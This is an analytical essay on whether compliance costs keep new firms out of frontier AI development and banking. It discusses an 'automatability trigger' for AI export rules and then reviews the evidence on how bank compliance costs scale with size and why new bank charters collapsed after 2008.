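O'Keefe and Frazier propose an "automatability trigger," a clause that delays a duty until AI can cheaply do the work of complying. Their example is an imagined law that fines anyone who exports the weights of certain dangerous models without authorization. It covers models that cost more than $10 million to train and would either raise a novice's chance of engineering a pathogen by 50% or halve the cost of engineering one. Determining whether a model is that dangerous currently takes expensive work by human experts, which a large developer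 can afford but a small one may not.

Under the trigger, the law would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe models, miss no more than 1% of dangerous ones, and produce a summary that people could check. Every covered company would be able to buy it on fair terms for at most $10,000 per model. That cost is still fixed, but too small to keep out any firm that has spent $10 million on training. Unlike revenue and compute thresholds, which limit which firms pay, the trigger caps the cost for every covered firm.

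However, the cap applies only to the test. A company whose model turned out to be dangerous would still lose the right to export the weights freely, which could cost a developer whose business depends on open models far more than any evaluation.

The accuracy requirement is also harder to meet than it looks. For the Secretary to be 95% confident that the test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, the test would have to catch about 300 of them in a row. Few such models exist, and confirming that each one was dangerous would take the human studies that the test is meant to replace. Researchers could make dangerous models to validate the test, but that would be risky. O'Keefe and Frazier themselves warn that someone could use an automated test to train a model to be better at engineering pathogens.

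O'Keefe and Frazier accept that the trigger might start a law too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the tools to detect them. They also argue that passing such a law would encourage companies to build the tools by promising a market for them. That should work for independent software firms, but a frontier developer that dislikes the duty has an incentive not to build the tool, because the duty can't begin until someone does. Developers also know more than anyone about testing their own models, so the subsidies and advance purchase commitments that O'Keefe and Frazier suggest would matter a good deal.

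### Where the three views part

Some people think the rules entrench incumbents, some think compute costs do, and others think it depends on how the rule is designed. They disagree about five factual questions.

1. Are compliance costs really fixed? The entrenchment argument needs them to grow much more slowly than the firm. HSBC, a global bank, once estimated that it spent $750 million to $800 million a year on compliance with financial-crime rules, a figure O'Keefe and Frazier cite. No small bank could survive a fixed cost of that size, so much of it must grow with the number of customers and transactions. Frontier duties attach mostly to models and may behave differently.

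2. Have such costs reduced entry elsewhere? O'Keefe and Frazier cite a study by Rebecca Janßen and colleagues, who found that Europe's data-protection law led about a third of the apps on Google's app store to exit. App makers need almost no compute, however, so someone who thinks compute dominates can accept that finding and deny that it carries over. Banks, which need a good deal of capital before they open, make a closer comparison.

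3. How large are compliance costs beside compute? The answer depends on whose compute bill is the yardstick, since a leader's may be hundreds of times a follower's. It also depends on whether the bill covers only the final training run or the research before it. For entry, though, the profit left after compute matters more than either bill.

4. Do thresholds work? SB 53's supporters rely on them to spare small firms, while Sacks expects a fixed compute line to catch more firms every year. O'Keefe and Frazier add that newer reasoning models have loosened the link between training compute and ability, which is why some proposals now use a company's total spending on AI instead. What matters for entry is whether firms below a line grow past it or stop short.

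5. Does delay matter more than spending? If followers catch up in about six months, a six-month wait could use up most of the period in which a new model earns a premium. That is a loss on the scale of the compute bill, and automation can't reduce it. A person who is right that paperwork is trivial beside compute could still be wrong about a law that makes developers wait.

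## How compliance costs grow with bank size

Banking is a good industry for testing whether compliance costs behave like fixed costs, because thousands of American banks, from tiny rural lenders to institutions with billions in assets, do much the same business under many of the same rules. The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), the association of state banking regulators, surveys them every year about their compliance costs. Banks also file detailed accounts with the government, so researchers can compare each bank's compliance costs with its other spending.

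In *Scale Matters* (St. Louis Fed, 2016), Drew Dahl, Andrew Meyer and Michelle Neely used the 2015 survey to calculate each bank's compliance costs as a share of its noninterest expense. Bankers had reported what they spent on compliance in 2014 in five categories: staff, data processing, accounting, consulting and legal work. Noninterest expense is what a bank spends on running itself, including compliance but excluding the interest it pays to depositors and lenders.

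Compliance costs were 8.7% of noninterest expense at banks with less than $100 million in assets and 2.9% at banks with $1 billion to $10 billion.

| Bank's assets | Banks in sample | Average compliance cost | Share of noninterest expense | Implied noninterest expense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $100 million | 113 | $163,800 | 8.7% | $1.9 million |
| $100–250 million | 154 | $268,500 | 5.9% | $4.6 million |
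| $250–500 million | 121 | $483,600 | 5.3% | $9.1 million |
| $500 million–$1 billion | 45 | $764,200 | 4.2% | $18.2 million |
| $1–10 billion | 36 | $1,843,500 | 2.9% | $63.6 million |

The St. Louis Fed did not publish the last column or an elasticity. The column divides average cost by average share. The result is a rough estimate because the published share is the average of each bank's percentage, which can differ from the ratio of the two averages.

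Between the smallest and largest groups, compliance cost rises about 11-fold and implied noninterest expense about 34-fold. The elasticity is therefore roughly

ε = ln(11.3) / ln(33.8) ≈ 0.69.

At that elasticity, a bank ten times larger spends about five times as much on compliance, so compliance takes up half as large a share of its expenses. This gives larger banks a real advantage, but the costs are far from purely fixed. The largest banks spend 11 times the $163,800 that the smallest spend. If the costs were purely fixed, the largest banks would also spend $163,800, or about 0.26% of their expenses.

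The elasticity is also fairly steady across bank sizes, at 0.56, 0.85, 0.66 and 0.70 from each size group to the next. If compliance costs were a lump sum plus a constant percentage, it would climb toward 1. Fitting that formula to the smallest and largest groups gives a lump sum of about $113,000 and a rate of 2.7%, but it predicts $361,000 for the middle group, a quarter less than those banks reported. Compliance costs in banking seem instead to build up in layers, with banks taking on more duties, staff and systems as they grow.

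Larger banks spend a smaller share of their expenses on compliance, but they don't seem to comply less well. The economists checked the confidential ratings that examiners give each bank's management. Sixteen of the 36 largest banks had the top rating, compared with 22 of the 113 smallest. Among the smallest banks, those with the top rating spent 6.8% of their expenses on compliance and the rest spent 9.1%. Some of the small banks' burden may therefore come from weak management, or from the extra work that examiners demand after a poor rating. Among top-rated banks alone, the smallest spent 6.8% and the largest 3.0%, a noticeably narrower gap than in the full sample.

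The St. Louis Fed's follow-up also reported a narrower gap. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* gives the shares as nearly 10% for the smallest banks and just over 5% for the largest. If the two groups' expenses still differed 34-fold, the elasticity would be about 0.8. A range of 0.7 to 0.8 is safer than any single figure.

*The Cost of Bank Regulation* (Elliehausen, 1998), an older Federal Reserve review, also reported economies of scale in complying with several separate regulations. It estimated that regulation cost banks about 12% to 13% of noninterest expense in 1991, and that perhaps half of this was incremental, meaning that banks did the work only because the law required it. A sensible lender would check a borrower's income anyway, so a banker answering a cost survey has to decide whether to count that time. Frontier AI developers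 that published safety frameworks before any law required them would have to decide whether to count that work too.

One survey in Elliehausen's review, which bears directly on newcomers, found that the cost of starting to comply with a new rule hardly depended on how many of its practices a bank had to change. Even a bank that already meets the rule has to read it, check its procedures and train its staff. Frequent small amendments could therefore cost more than one large one, a risk for AI laws whose definitions lawmakers expect to revisit every year.

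### Ten years of bankers' estimates

*Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (Siems, 2025), by the chief economist at CSBS, compares the smallest quarter of responding banks with the largest quarter in each annual survey from 2015 to 2024. Unlike the St. Louis Fed's measure, its measure is the share of each kind of spending that goes to compliance. The smallest banks spent 11.0% to 15.5% of payroll on compliance, depending on the year, and the largest spent 5.6% to 9.6%.

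The table sets Siems's ranges beside elasticities worked out from the St. Louis Fed's dollar figures, in the same rough way as before.

| Type of spending | Elasticity, 2014 | Compliance share, smallest quarter | Compliance share, largest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 0.96 | 16.8–31.1% | 13.7–20.8% |
| Personnel | 0.71 | 11.0–15.5% | 5.6–9.6% |
| Consulting | 0.68 | 49.2–63.7% | 18.8–30.3% |
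| Accounting and auditing | 0.64 | 41.2–49.9% | 25.7–39.9% |
| Data processing | 0.55 | 16.5–22.4% | 10.1–14.0% |

Legal costs are the exception in both sources, growing almost in proportion to bank size. Siems found a statistically significant gap in only one of the ten years, 2017. Banks probably call in lawyers when a loan, a merger or a complaint goes wrong, and bigger banks have more of all three. Data processing comes closest to a fixed cost, presumably because even a tiny bank needs software that produces the required reports.

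Bigger banks spend a smaller share on compliance but many more dollars, so Siems's conclusion that "fixed regulatory costs do not scale with bank size" goes further than the data support. The gap in the share of payroll spent on compliance also narrowed. In 2015 the smallest banks' share was 2.2 times the largest banks', and by 2024 it was 1.4 times, mostly because the largest banks' share had risen from 5.6% to 9.6%. Over the same years the cut-off for the largest quarter of banks rose from $441 million in assets to $922 million. Economies of scale alone should have pushed these bigger banks' share down. Duties that begin at $500 million or $1 billion in assets may have pushed it up, though a change in which banks answered the survey could also explain the rise.

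All of these figures depend on what bankers choose to report. The St. Louis Fed economists warn that small banks may exaggerate their costs, since complaints can win them lighter rules. Siems assumes the reports are accurate, but Siems and Ross, in *Too Small to Scale*, concede that what one banker calls compliance another might call operations. Alvero, Ando and Xiao, in *Watch What They Do*, repeat a criticism that such estimates are "fundamentally flawed" and propose inferring costs from banks' behavior instead.

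Small banks would have to have exaggerated their costs to an extreme degree for the advantage of size to disappear. If banks under $100 million had overstated their costs by 25% and the largest had reported accurately, the elasticity would be 0.75 instead of 0.69. Costs would be proportional to size only if the smallest banks had reported three times what they spent.

Non-response is harder to assess. Between 9.0% and 12.4% of American banks gave usable answers in each year of Siems's data, and the 370 in 2024 amount to about 92 per quartile. Bankers overwhelmed by paperwork might skip the survey or be especially eager to answer it. Chance is unlikely to explain ten years of similar results, but the same kind of banker may have answered every year. The St. Louis Fed's sample also shrank, from 974 respondents to 469, mostly because the study excluded banks that had incomplete data or fell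 outside its definition of a community bank.

The surveys also reach only banks that still exist. The number of American commercial banks fell from 5,338 to 3,914 over the ten years Siems studied. If the banks with the heaviest burdens were the most likely to sell, the survivors' answers understate the burden on small banks. The surveys miss banks that never opened, so studying the collapse in new bank formation requires separate evidence.

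### Why the burden peaks in the middle

The bank surveys suggest that the compliance share keeps falling as a firm grows, but across the whole American economy it rises before it falls. In *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) found that compliance takes the largest share of wages at firms with around 500 employees, where the share is about 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

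"The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States" estimates compliance costs from the work employees do, rather than by asking companies. It uses O*NET, a government database that describes American occupations through 19,636 short statements of workers' tasks. The paper searches these statements for words such as "regulation" and "statutes," then removes false matches by hand, such as "codes" that refer to computer programming. This leaves 829 tasks related to regulation. The paper then scores each occupation by how much of its work those tasks make up. Compliance officers score highest, at 0.343, which means that about a third of their time goes directly to regulatory work.

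The last step combined the scores with a government survey of wages and jobs at about 1.2 million workplaces between 2002 and 2014. For each firm,

RegIndex = 100 × Σ(occupation's score × wages paid to it) / total wages.

The average firm had a RegIndex of 1.34, meaning that 1.34% of its wages went to compliance work. A firm with one compliance officer and nine salespeople, each earning $100,000, would have a RegIndex of 3.43 if the salespeople did no compliance work.

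The measure picks up real changes in regulation. It jumped at credit-card issuers after Congress restricted their fees in 2009 and stayed flat at similar lenders. It also avoids the exaggeration problem, because firms reporting job titles and wages aren't trying to win lighter rules. But it gives an occupation the same score at every firm, so it could miss compliance work at small firms where everyone does a little of it. Trebbi and colleagues checked this with 14 million job advertisements and found that, for the same occupation, mid-sized firms asked for the most regulatory skills, with a peak at around 800 employees. That is reassuring, although job advertisements don't capture compliance work that founders do themselves.

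They tested three explanations for the peak: fixed costs, exemptions for small firms, and uneven enforcement. The evidence supported the first two. Larger firms concentrate compliance work among specialists, whose share of the compliance wage bill is almost three times as high in firms with 5,000 employees as in firms with 50. Specialists are efficient, but only firms with enough compliance work can afford them. Exemptions explain the rising side of the curve, because small firms avoid many rules but lose their exemptions as they grow.

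To see how the two effects combine, suppose workers earn $50,000 on average, every firm spends 1% of its wage bill complying with basic rules, and firms with 500 or more employees each spend another $500,000 a year complying with additional rules.

- A firm with 100 employees spends 1% of wages on compliance.
- A firm with 500 employees spends 3%.
- A firm with 5,000 employees spends 1.2%.

Enforcement might also explain why compliance takes a larger share of wages as firms grow to around 500 employees, if inspectors rarely visited small firms and those firms complied less as a result. To separate the effects of rules and enforcement, Trebbi and colleagues sorted the 829 tasks by whether firms spent more on them after federal agencies wrote more rules or after agencies hired more regulatory staff. Compliance's share of wages was 0.57 percentage points higher at firms with around 500 employees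 than at the smallest firms, and tasks that respond to rules accounted for 0.55 points of that difference. The share spent on tasks that respond to enforcement was about the same at every firm size. The sorting is imprecise, since about a third of the tasks responded similarly to both, but the results suggest that enforcement explains little of the peak.

The banks' share falls over roughly the range where the economy-wide share rises, so the two bodies of evidence seem to conflict. Assuming that half of a bank's noninterest expense goes to pay and that pay averages $60,000 per employee, banks in the smallest group in the St. Louis Fed's table average about 16 employees and those in the largest about 530. The most likely reason for the difference is that even a tiny bank faces regular examinations and many banking rules, while a tiny firm in another industry is exempt from many of the rules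 that apply to its larger rivals. The bank data would then show the effect of fixed costs when there are few exemptions. Measurement may also matter, since the bank figures rely on bankers' own estimates and the economy-wide figures on job descriptions.

Fixed compliance costs also seem to favor large firms less outside banking. The compliance share of wages falls by only about 15% from a firm of 500 employees to the largest firms. At the banks' elasticity of 0.69, a tenfold increase in size would halve the share. Applying the bank figures to every industry would therefore overstate how much large firms gain from spreading compliance costs.

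Trebbi and colleagues' measure of compliance costs leaves out some costs that matter for entry. It covers wages, plus equipment in one version, at existing firms, and doesn't separately capture the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up systems, which a new firm has to pay first. It also excludes outside lawyers, auditors and consultants. Trebbi and colleagues consider that omission minor because surveys put outside advisers at 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. The share is higher at community banks. In the St. Louis Fed's table, legal, accounting and consulting work made up about 22% of compliance costs at the smallest banks and about 25% at the largest. Because those shares are similar, leaving this work out would lower measured costs across bank sizes more than it would change how costs vary with size.

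### The mid-sized challenger

In frontier AI, the relationship between a developer's size and the share of revenue it spends on compliance depends on which law applies. The $500 million revenue threshold in California and New York should produce a peak like the one Trebbi and colleagues describe, but sharper, because most of the duties begin at that threshold. If those duties cost $20 million a year, a developer with $400 million in revenue pays almost none of it, one with $600 million pays 3.3% of revenue, and one of Anthropic's size, with $65 billion, pays 0.03%. The EU's systemic-risk rules have no revenue threshold, so the share should fall with size from the start, as it does for banks.

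The peak at 500 employees can't be used to predict where an AI developer's burden would peak, because it reflects decades of American rules on everything from mine safety to hospital insurance. But an exemption for AI developers would likewise move the burden from firms that are starting to firms that are growing. In an article for Fortune (2024), the economists wrote that exemptions can help small firms enter but create "a big hill to climb" when those firms want to expand.

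In AI, the same pattern would put the highest relative compliance costs on developers that have found their first customers but are still smaller than the few companies they hope to compete with. A challenger at that stage has often raised money on the promise of growing quickly, and it must take on compliance costs while still spending heavily on compute. Trebbi and colleagues also found that firms operating in several states spend a larger share of wages on compliance than single-state firms of the same size. New York's framework is nearly a copy of California's, which should reduce this extra burden for AI developers, but Illinois's yearly audit will add to it.

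Postponing a duty still makes it less of a deterrent to entry. Suppose a start-up expects to cross the revenue line in five years and its investors want a 30% annual return. In today's decision, a yearly compliance bill that begins then counts for only 27% as much as the same bill beginning now (1/1.3⁵ ≈ 0.27). It counts for even less if the start-up may never cross the line and so never have to pay. The exemption gives no such help to a new lab inside an established technology company, because California counts affiliates' revenue. The lab is over the line from its first model, although its parent can usually afford the bill.

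## Whether regulation stopped new banks from forming

The R Street Institute cites the undisputed fall in the number of American community banks as evidence that rules keep new firms out. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Federal Reserve Board economists Adams and Gramlich (2014) counted an average of more than 130 new banks a year from 1976 to 2009, and four in total from 2010 to 2015. They counted only de novo banks, which are new enterprises rather than subsidiaries of existing banks. The only one to open in 2013 was the Bank of Bird-in-Hand in Pennsylvania, according to the Richmond Fed's *Who Wants to Start a Bank?* Entry had slumped before, to 28 new banks in 1993 and 25 in 1994, but it soon recovered.

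A lack of new banks explains most of the fall in the number of American banks after 2007. McCord and Prescott (2014), in *The Financial Crisis, the Collapse of Bank Entry*, found that the number of commercial banks fell by 14% between 2007 and 2013, even though banks left the industry, through failure or sale, at about the same rate as before the crisis. McCord, Prescott and Sablik (2015), in *Explaining the Decline in the Number of Banks since the Great Recession*, simulated normal entry and found that the total would have fallen by only 269, instead of the actual 836. The lack of new banks therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the decline. The simulation doesn't explain why so few people started banks.

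The possible causes occurred at nearly the same time. The Fed cut short-term interest rates to near zero in late 2008, during the worst recession since the 1930s. In August 2009 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), whose approval a new bank needs to take insured deposits, lengthened the period of close supervision for many new banks. In July 2010 President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act, the main regulatory response to the financial crisis.

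### Predicting new banks county by county

Adams and Gramlich tried to separate these causes by looking at where banks opened as well as when. Their unit was the county-year, meaning one American county in one year, and in 97% of county-years no bank opened. They fitted an ordered probit, a statistical model that turns a county's circumstances into a score and the score into the probability of zero, one, two or more new banks. In simplified form,

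score = β₁X + β₂ ln(i) + β₃r + β₄R + ε.

X measures local demand, such as population and income. The federal funds rate, i, is the short-term interest rate the Fed steers, r measures how risky local borrowers are, and ε is chance. The βs are the weights that best fit the historical record. The score stands in for V − K − F, the profit a founder expects to have left after all the costs of entry.

R is a set of dummy variables, each of which is 0 until a major banking law arrives and 1 in every year afterward. The variable for the post-crisis rules changes to 1 in 2010. Adams and Gramlich considered measuring regulation by pages of rules or required capital, but a page count would miss that uncertainty about how officials will enforce a rule can also deter founders.

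They fitted the model to data from 1976 to 2013, and again to data from 1999 to 2013, a period for which they could add unemployment and credit records. The model fitted to the shorter period predicts 136 new banks under 2006 conditions, close to the 145 that opened that year. Under 2013 conditions, with the 2010 switch left off, it predicts 34. A weak economy and low interest rates would therefore have cut new charters by 75% without any change in regulation. Under 2006 conditions with the switch on, it predicts 9, a fall of 94%. The model fitted to the longer period gives nearly the same predictions of 143, 35 and 7.

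The two percentages add up to 169% because either cause could have put off many of the same founders. Suppose 100 groups would each have opened a bank in 2006. The weak economy alone would put off 75 of them, and whatever changed in 2010 would alone put off 94. If the two overlap at random, 6% of the 25 groups not put off by the economy would still open a bank, which is one or two banks.

The same example shows why the 75% figure doesn't mean regulation was a minor cause. If the post-2010 change disappeared while the economy stayed weak, 25 of the 100 groups would open a bank. If the economy recovered while the post-2010 change remained, only 6 would. In the model itself, removing the change in 2013 would have raised the number of new banks from about 2 to 34.

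That reasoning treats the switch as a measure of regulation, which Adams and Gramlich don't claim it is. It turns on everywhere in 2010, so it also reflects anything else that changed around then, such as investors' new fear of bank failures or some special harm from near-zero interest rates. They conclude that regulation could have caused between none and 93% of the decline.

Their lower limit for the economy's share is less firm than it looks. The table below shows the most revealing results they got when they reran the model under other assumptions. Each cell gives the result for the 1999–2013 data, then for the 1976–2013 data.

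| Assumption | Fall in charters from the economy alone | Fall from the switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred model | 75%, 76% | 94%, 95% |
| Switch turns on in 2009 | 62%, 61% | 85%, 88% |
| Switch turns on in 2008 | 86%, 82% | 48%, 60% |
| Interest rate enters as a plain percentage | 52%, 31% | 97%, 98% |
| Founders react to last year's conditions | −1%, 13% | 98%, 98% |

The interest-rate row matters because the preferred model uses the logarithm of the rate, so a fall from 2% to 1% does as much harm as a fall from 4% to 2%. Rates fell from roughly 5% in 2006 to 0.1% in 2013, and about 60% of the estimated damage from that drop comes from rates below 1.1%, the lowest level before the crisis. Adams and Gramlich present the estimate from the plain-percentage version as a lower bound, but it is much lower than the "at least 75%" in their abstract.

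They dismiss the last row as implausible, with some reason. In the shorter data it implies that bad conditions slightly increased entry, and it predicts only 104 new banks for 2006. But organizing a bank normally takes 10 to 12 months from conception to opening, according to Bracewell's *FDIC Action Encourages De Novo Bank Charter Applications*, a 2016 note from a law firm that has chartered dozens of them, so a bank that opened in 2009 probably began as a plan in 2008. The model's strongest case for the economy as the cause depends on founders reacting within the year.

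The shorter data set has 46,619 county-years, but only 15 yearly observations for separating the effect of interest rates from that of the 2010 switch, because each has the same value in every county in a given year. Interest rates were near zero in all four years with the switch on, and 2009 was the only full year with near-zero rates and the switch off.

### Profits, costs and branches

Adams and Gramlich also looked for evidence of regulation's effects outside their model. They compared banks' net interest margins, the difference between what a bank earns on loans and securities and what it pays depositors, as a share of assets. New banks' margins closely followed the federal funds rate, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.65 for existing small banks. Existing banks still have loans they made when rates were higher, while new banks keep about a fifth of their assets in the overnight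 market. Low rates therefore hurt new banks most, which supports the economic explanation.

But McCord and colleagues cite two Kansas City Fed economists who found that banks' net interest income in the years after the crisis was similar to that after the 2001 recession and higher than that after the 1981–82 recession. Many more banks opened in both of those earlier recoveries, so thin margins can't be the whole explanation.

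Adams and Gramlich then looked at noninterest expense, which should include most compliance costs. As a share of assets, it hardly changed at existing banks of any size after the crisis, which rules out a large rise in total running costs. Compliance costs could still have risen, because banks don't report them separately and savings elsewhere could have hidden the increase, as McCord and colleagues note. Even without such savings, the increase would be hard to see. Compliance took 8.7% of noninterest expense at the smallest banks in the St. Louis Fed's survey, so a 50% jump in compliance costs would raise the total by about 4%. For a bank with running costs of 3% of assets, that would be an increase to about 3.1%.

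The flat line also leaves out founders who gave up, and too few banks opened after 2010 to give a reliable average for new banks.

The third trace, which is more useful, is that existing banks also stopped opening branches in places that were new to them. Since 1990, the correlation between this kind of expansion and the number of new banks had been 0.93. A rule that applies only to new banks can't explain why existing banks stopped expanding. New credit unions, which Adams and Gramlich left out of their model, also became much rarer. So something affected nearly everyone who might have opened a bank or a branch.

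The common cause could still be regulation, since Dodd-Frank's mortgage rules and the tougher capital requirements covered old banks as well as new ones. The correlation also shows only that new charters and expansion rise and fall together, not that they fell by the same amount. If new charters fell by 99% and expansion by 60%, the correlation could be just as high, and rules aimed at new banks could explain the difference.

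### The case for technology

By 2026 the economy had recovered and interest rates had risen, but new banks were still scarce, so the Kansas City Fed looked for slower-moving causes. *Determinants of De Novo Bank Formation* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2026) used one national count of new banks for each year from 1960 to 2023. It fitted a Poisson regression, a model for counts in which each factor raises or lowers the expected number by a percentage. The factors were economic growth, the federal funds rate, two population trends, a 1997 tax break for small banks, private investment in information technology (IT), and two measures of regulation. The regulation measures were the number of pages in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its rules, and the average capital of newly opened banks.

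The comparison starts with every factor at its average, which gives a prediction of 182 new banks a year, and then changes one factor at a time by one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average).

| Factor | One standard deviation higher | One standard deviation lower |
|---|---|---|
| IT investment | −88 | +172 |
| Opening capital | −57 | +82 |
| Federal Register pages | −34 | +42 |
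| Federal funds rate | +75 | −53 |
| GDP growth | +20 | −18 |

IT investment has the largest effect, and Jones and colleagues conclude that technology was the main cause of the recent decline. Online and mobile services let a large bank serve a distant town without a branch, which makes that town a less attractive place to start a bank.

The effects of regulation and technology are closer in size if the two regulatory measures move together. Raising both by one standard deviation multiplies the expected number of banks by 0.81 and then by 0.69, a fall of 44%, compared with 48% for IT investment. Technology has the larger total effect mainly because it has moved much further from its average than regulation has, and no policy will reverse that.

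Under 2023 conditions the model predicts 16 new banks, and nine opened that year. Jones and colleagues say that cutting both regulatory measures by one standard deviation would add 13 banks a year, but in their conclusion they give the gain as "about five to six." The larger number fits their results. The effects in the table imply increases of 23% for fewer pages and 45% for less capital, and 16 × 1.23 × 1.45 is about 29, a gain of 13. Starting from about seven banks, roughly the yearly average since 2010, would give a gain of five or six. Either gain is small compared with the 185 banks a year that opened from 1960 to 2006.

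The ranking of causes is doubtful, partly because the sample has only 64 observations for eight factors, many of which drift steadily in one direction. IT investment rose over almost the whole period, so its coefficient can pick up the effects of anything else that rose, such as bank concentration. The four largest banks held 6.2% of the industry's assets in 1984 and 44.2% in 2011, according to the Richmond Fed.

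A slow trend is also a poor explanation for a sudden collapse. Jones and colleagues show that the number of new banks, as a share of existing banks, peaked at around 2.5% in every business cycle until the Great Recession. Computers transformed banking between 1960 and 2007 without lowering those peaks. The model also predicted the recent decline somewhat too early, as we would expect if it attributed an abrupt event to a gradual trend. Mobile banking spread quickly after 2007, which would fit the timing better, but that would make technology one more cause that arrived with the crisis.

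The study's appendix supports that version. When Jones and colleagues add the share of customers who bank online or by phone, IT investment is no longer statistically significant and digital banking has the negative effect. When they add internet access instead, the estimated effect of technology on new banks is positive and that of regulation grows. The size of the regulatory effect therefore depends on which kind of technology the model includes.

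Their measures of regulation are also weak, as they partly acknowledge. The Federal Register covers everything from aviation to fisheries, and a page that relaxes a rule counts the same as a page that tightens one. The FDIC counted 157 final rules and programs that applied to community banks from 2008 to 2019, but these may barely change a count of tens of thousands of pages a year. A noisy measure usually makes a cause look weaker than it is, so the study may understate the effect of regulation.

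Opening capital has the opposite problem, because it reflects more than what regulators require. A founder who needs expensive software will raise more money even if the supervisor doesn't ask for it. The average also covers only banks that opened, and McCord and colleagues counted none in 2012.

### The bankers' case and the seven-year rule

Bankers mostly blame regulation. In a survey by the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at George Mason University, the median community bank went from one compliance employee to two in the three years after Dodd-Frank. More than 80% of respondents said their compliance costs had risen by more than 5%. Jim Marshall, who runs a small bank in North Carolina, told the Richmond Fed that new rules had added steps to every loan, so ten $10,000 loans cost ten times as much to process as one $100,000 loan. The Mercatus survey, like the other compliance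 surveys, covers only banks that were already open.

*The Consequences of Fewer Banks in the U.S. Banking System* (Bowman, 2023) offers better evidence because it concerns people who wanted to enter. Michelle Bowman, a Federal Reserve governor, describes "charter strips," in which investors with a new business model buy a small existing bank for its license and replace its management and products. They do this because it is often faster and cheaper than starting a bank, and because the purchased bank avoids the extra capital requirements and limits that apply to new ones. If technology or weak demand had made banking unattractive, these investors would not want a license.

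Bowman also points to technology companies that rent access to an existing bank's license, and to nonbank lenders, which have made more mortgages than banks since 2016. These examples suggest that rules changed the form of entry as well as its amount, since some of the missing banks may exist as lenders without a banking license. She doesn't count charter strips, so it is hard to know how many missing banks they could replace. She accepts that low interest rates also discouraged founders.

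The most specific complaint is about the FDIC's rule of August 2009. Until then, new banks under its supervision had faced higher capital requirements and more frequent examinations for three years. The FDIC (2009) extended this to seven years, with an examination every 12 months, and required new banks to get its approval before making any important change to their business plans. The FDIC had reason to supervise new banks more closely, since 133 of the 1,042 banks that opened between 2000 and 2008 failed (12.8%), compared with 4.9% of established small banks, according to its *De Novo Banks* (2016). Many of the failures came in the fourth to seventh years, just after the close supervision ended.

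Suppose a new bank with $200 million in assets must hold capital equal to 8% of them, instead of 5%, for four extra years. It would need $6 million more from investors and $6 million less from depositors. The investors still own that money, so it isn't a sunk cost, but they expect a higher return than depositors do. If investors want 12% a year and depositors would have accepted 3%, the difference is $540,000 a year. For years four to seven, this is worth about $1.2 million on the day the bank opens. PYMNTS's *New Community Banks Face a $20 Million Starting Line* (2026) puts the starting line for a new community bank at $20 million, so the extra capital cost would be real but modest. This estimate uses invented figures and leaves out the effects of examinations and of having less freedom to change plans, which may matter more to an innovative bank.

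The rule's limited coverage is stronger evidence that it didn't cause the collapse. An FDIC staff memo by Eberley and Pearce (2016), *Rescission of Memorandum entitled Deposit Insurance Application Processing*, notes that it never applied to new banks under other federal regulators. Founders could have avoided it by applying for a national license or joining the Federal Reserve System, but almost nobody opened a bank of any kind.

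Bracewell, which represented the founders in question, also doubted that the seven years mattered most. In its experience, the main regulatory deterrent was the FDIC's informal message during the crisis that it would not consider insuring new banks. A refusal like that would affect every founder, whichever regulator supervised the bank, but it would not appear in any written rule. The FDIC received only 30 applications from 2011 to 2017, and it had approved six of them by the time Vedder Price, another law firm, published its note *Phoenix Rising*. The small number of applications could mean that founders expected a refusal or that they saw no profit in banking.

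### What happened when conditions changed back

In April 2016 the FDIC returned the de novo period to three years. ICBA (2016), the trade association for community banks, had asked for the change. Later research supported it. *Considering Bank Age and Performance for De Novo Status* (Jones, Myers and Wilkinson, 2022) found that new banks' finances differ substantially from those of older banks for three years and then come to resemble them.

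According to FHLB's *Could Now be the Time for De Novo Banks?* (2021), 15 banks opened in 2018, nine in 2019 and 15 in 2020. That was a clear improvement on four in six years, but still only about a tenth of the old rate. The Fed also started raising interest rates in late 2015, and the FDIC was telling founders that it welcomed applications. Because these changes and the rule change all came within about a year of each other, we can't tell from the small recovery which one founders had been waiting for.

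The return of normal interest rates is more informative. The FDIC said in 2016 that if Adams and Gramlich's model was accurate, new charters should rise as rates normalized. But McCord and colleagues had already noticed that the model, taken literally, predicts almost no entry even under 2006 conditions if the 2010 switch is still on. The Fed's target rate reached 5.25–5.5% in July 2023, slightly above its 2006 level, and nine banks opened that year. Adams and Gramlich had predicted the same number for 2006 conditions with the switch on. The exact match is luck, and the 2023 economy differed from the 2006 one in many ways.

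Still, low interest rates can't be the main explanation for the switch, because its effect continued for years after they ended. That weakens the case for the bottom end of Adams and Gramlich's range, where only the economy matters. It doesn't establish the top end, because digital banking also continued after low rates ended.

Federal regulators have since become much friendlier to new banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks, received 40 applications in 18 months (PYMNTS, *OCC Receives 40 New Bank Applications in 18 Months*, 2026). Ryan reports a surge in approvals for financial-technology and cryptocurrency firms (*Three ways banks can defend themselves against the fintech charter boom*, 2026). Applications clearly respond to regulators' attitudes, but openings have risen less so far. A New Orleans bank that opened in September was the seventh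 of 2026, with two more due within months (Reosti, *A New Orleans bank opens its doors as de novo pace quickens*, 2026). Since organizing a bank takes about a year, the full effect should show in 2027.

The two Federal Reserve studies give rough estimates of how many new banks deregulation could add. The Kansas City Fed's model implies about 13 more a year, and Adams and Gramlich's implies at most about 32 more in the conditions of 2013. A few dozen extra banks a year would matter to customers in some towns, but more than 130 used to form each year.

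### Why a yearly count can't settle it

Suppose the number of new banks in a year depends on the economy and a rule:

new banks = a + b × shock + c × rule + chance,

where "shock" is 1 in bad years and "rule" is 1 in years when the rule applies. If the shock and the rule arrive in the same year and stay, the two variables are identical, and the data can reveal only the sum b + c. If new banks fall from 130 to 5, then b + c is −125. A shock effect of −125 and a rule effect of zero fit as well as the reverse, and so does every split in between. Adding 3,000 counties doesn't help if every county gets the same shock and the same rule in the same year.

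More years of data help only if one possible cause changes while the other stays the same. Interest rates rose after 2022, which made low rates a less convincing explanation for why so few banks opened. No similar change has separated the effect of regulation from that of technology. A rule that covered some founders and not others could do so, even in a crisis. The 2009 rule covered only some founders, but too few banks opened in either group for a useful comparison.

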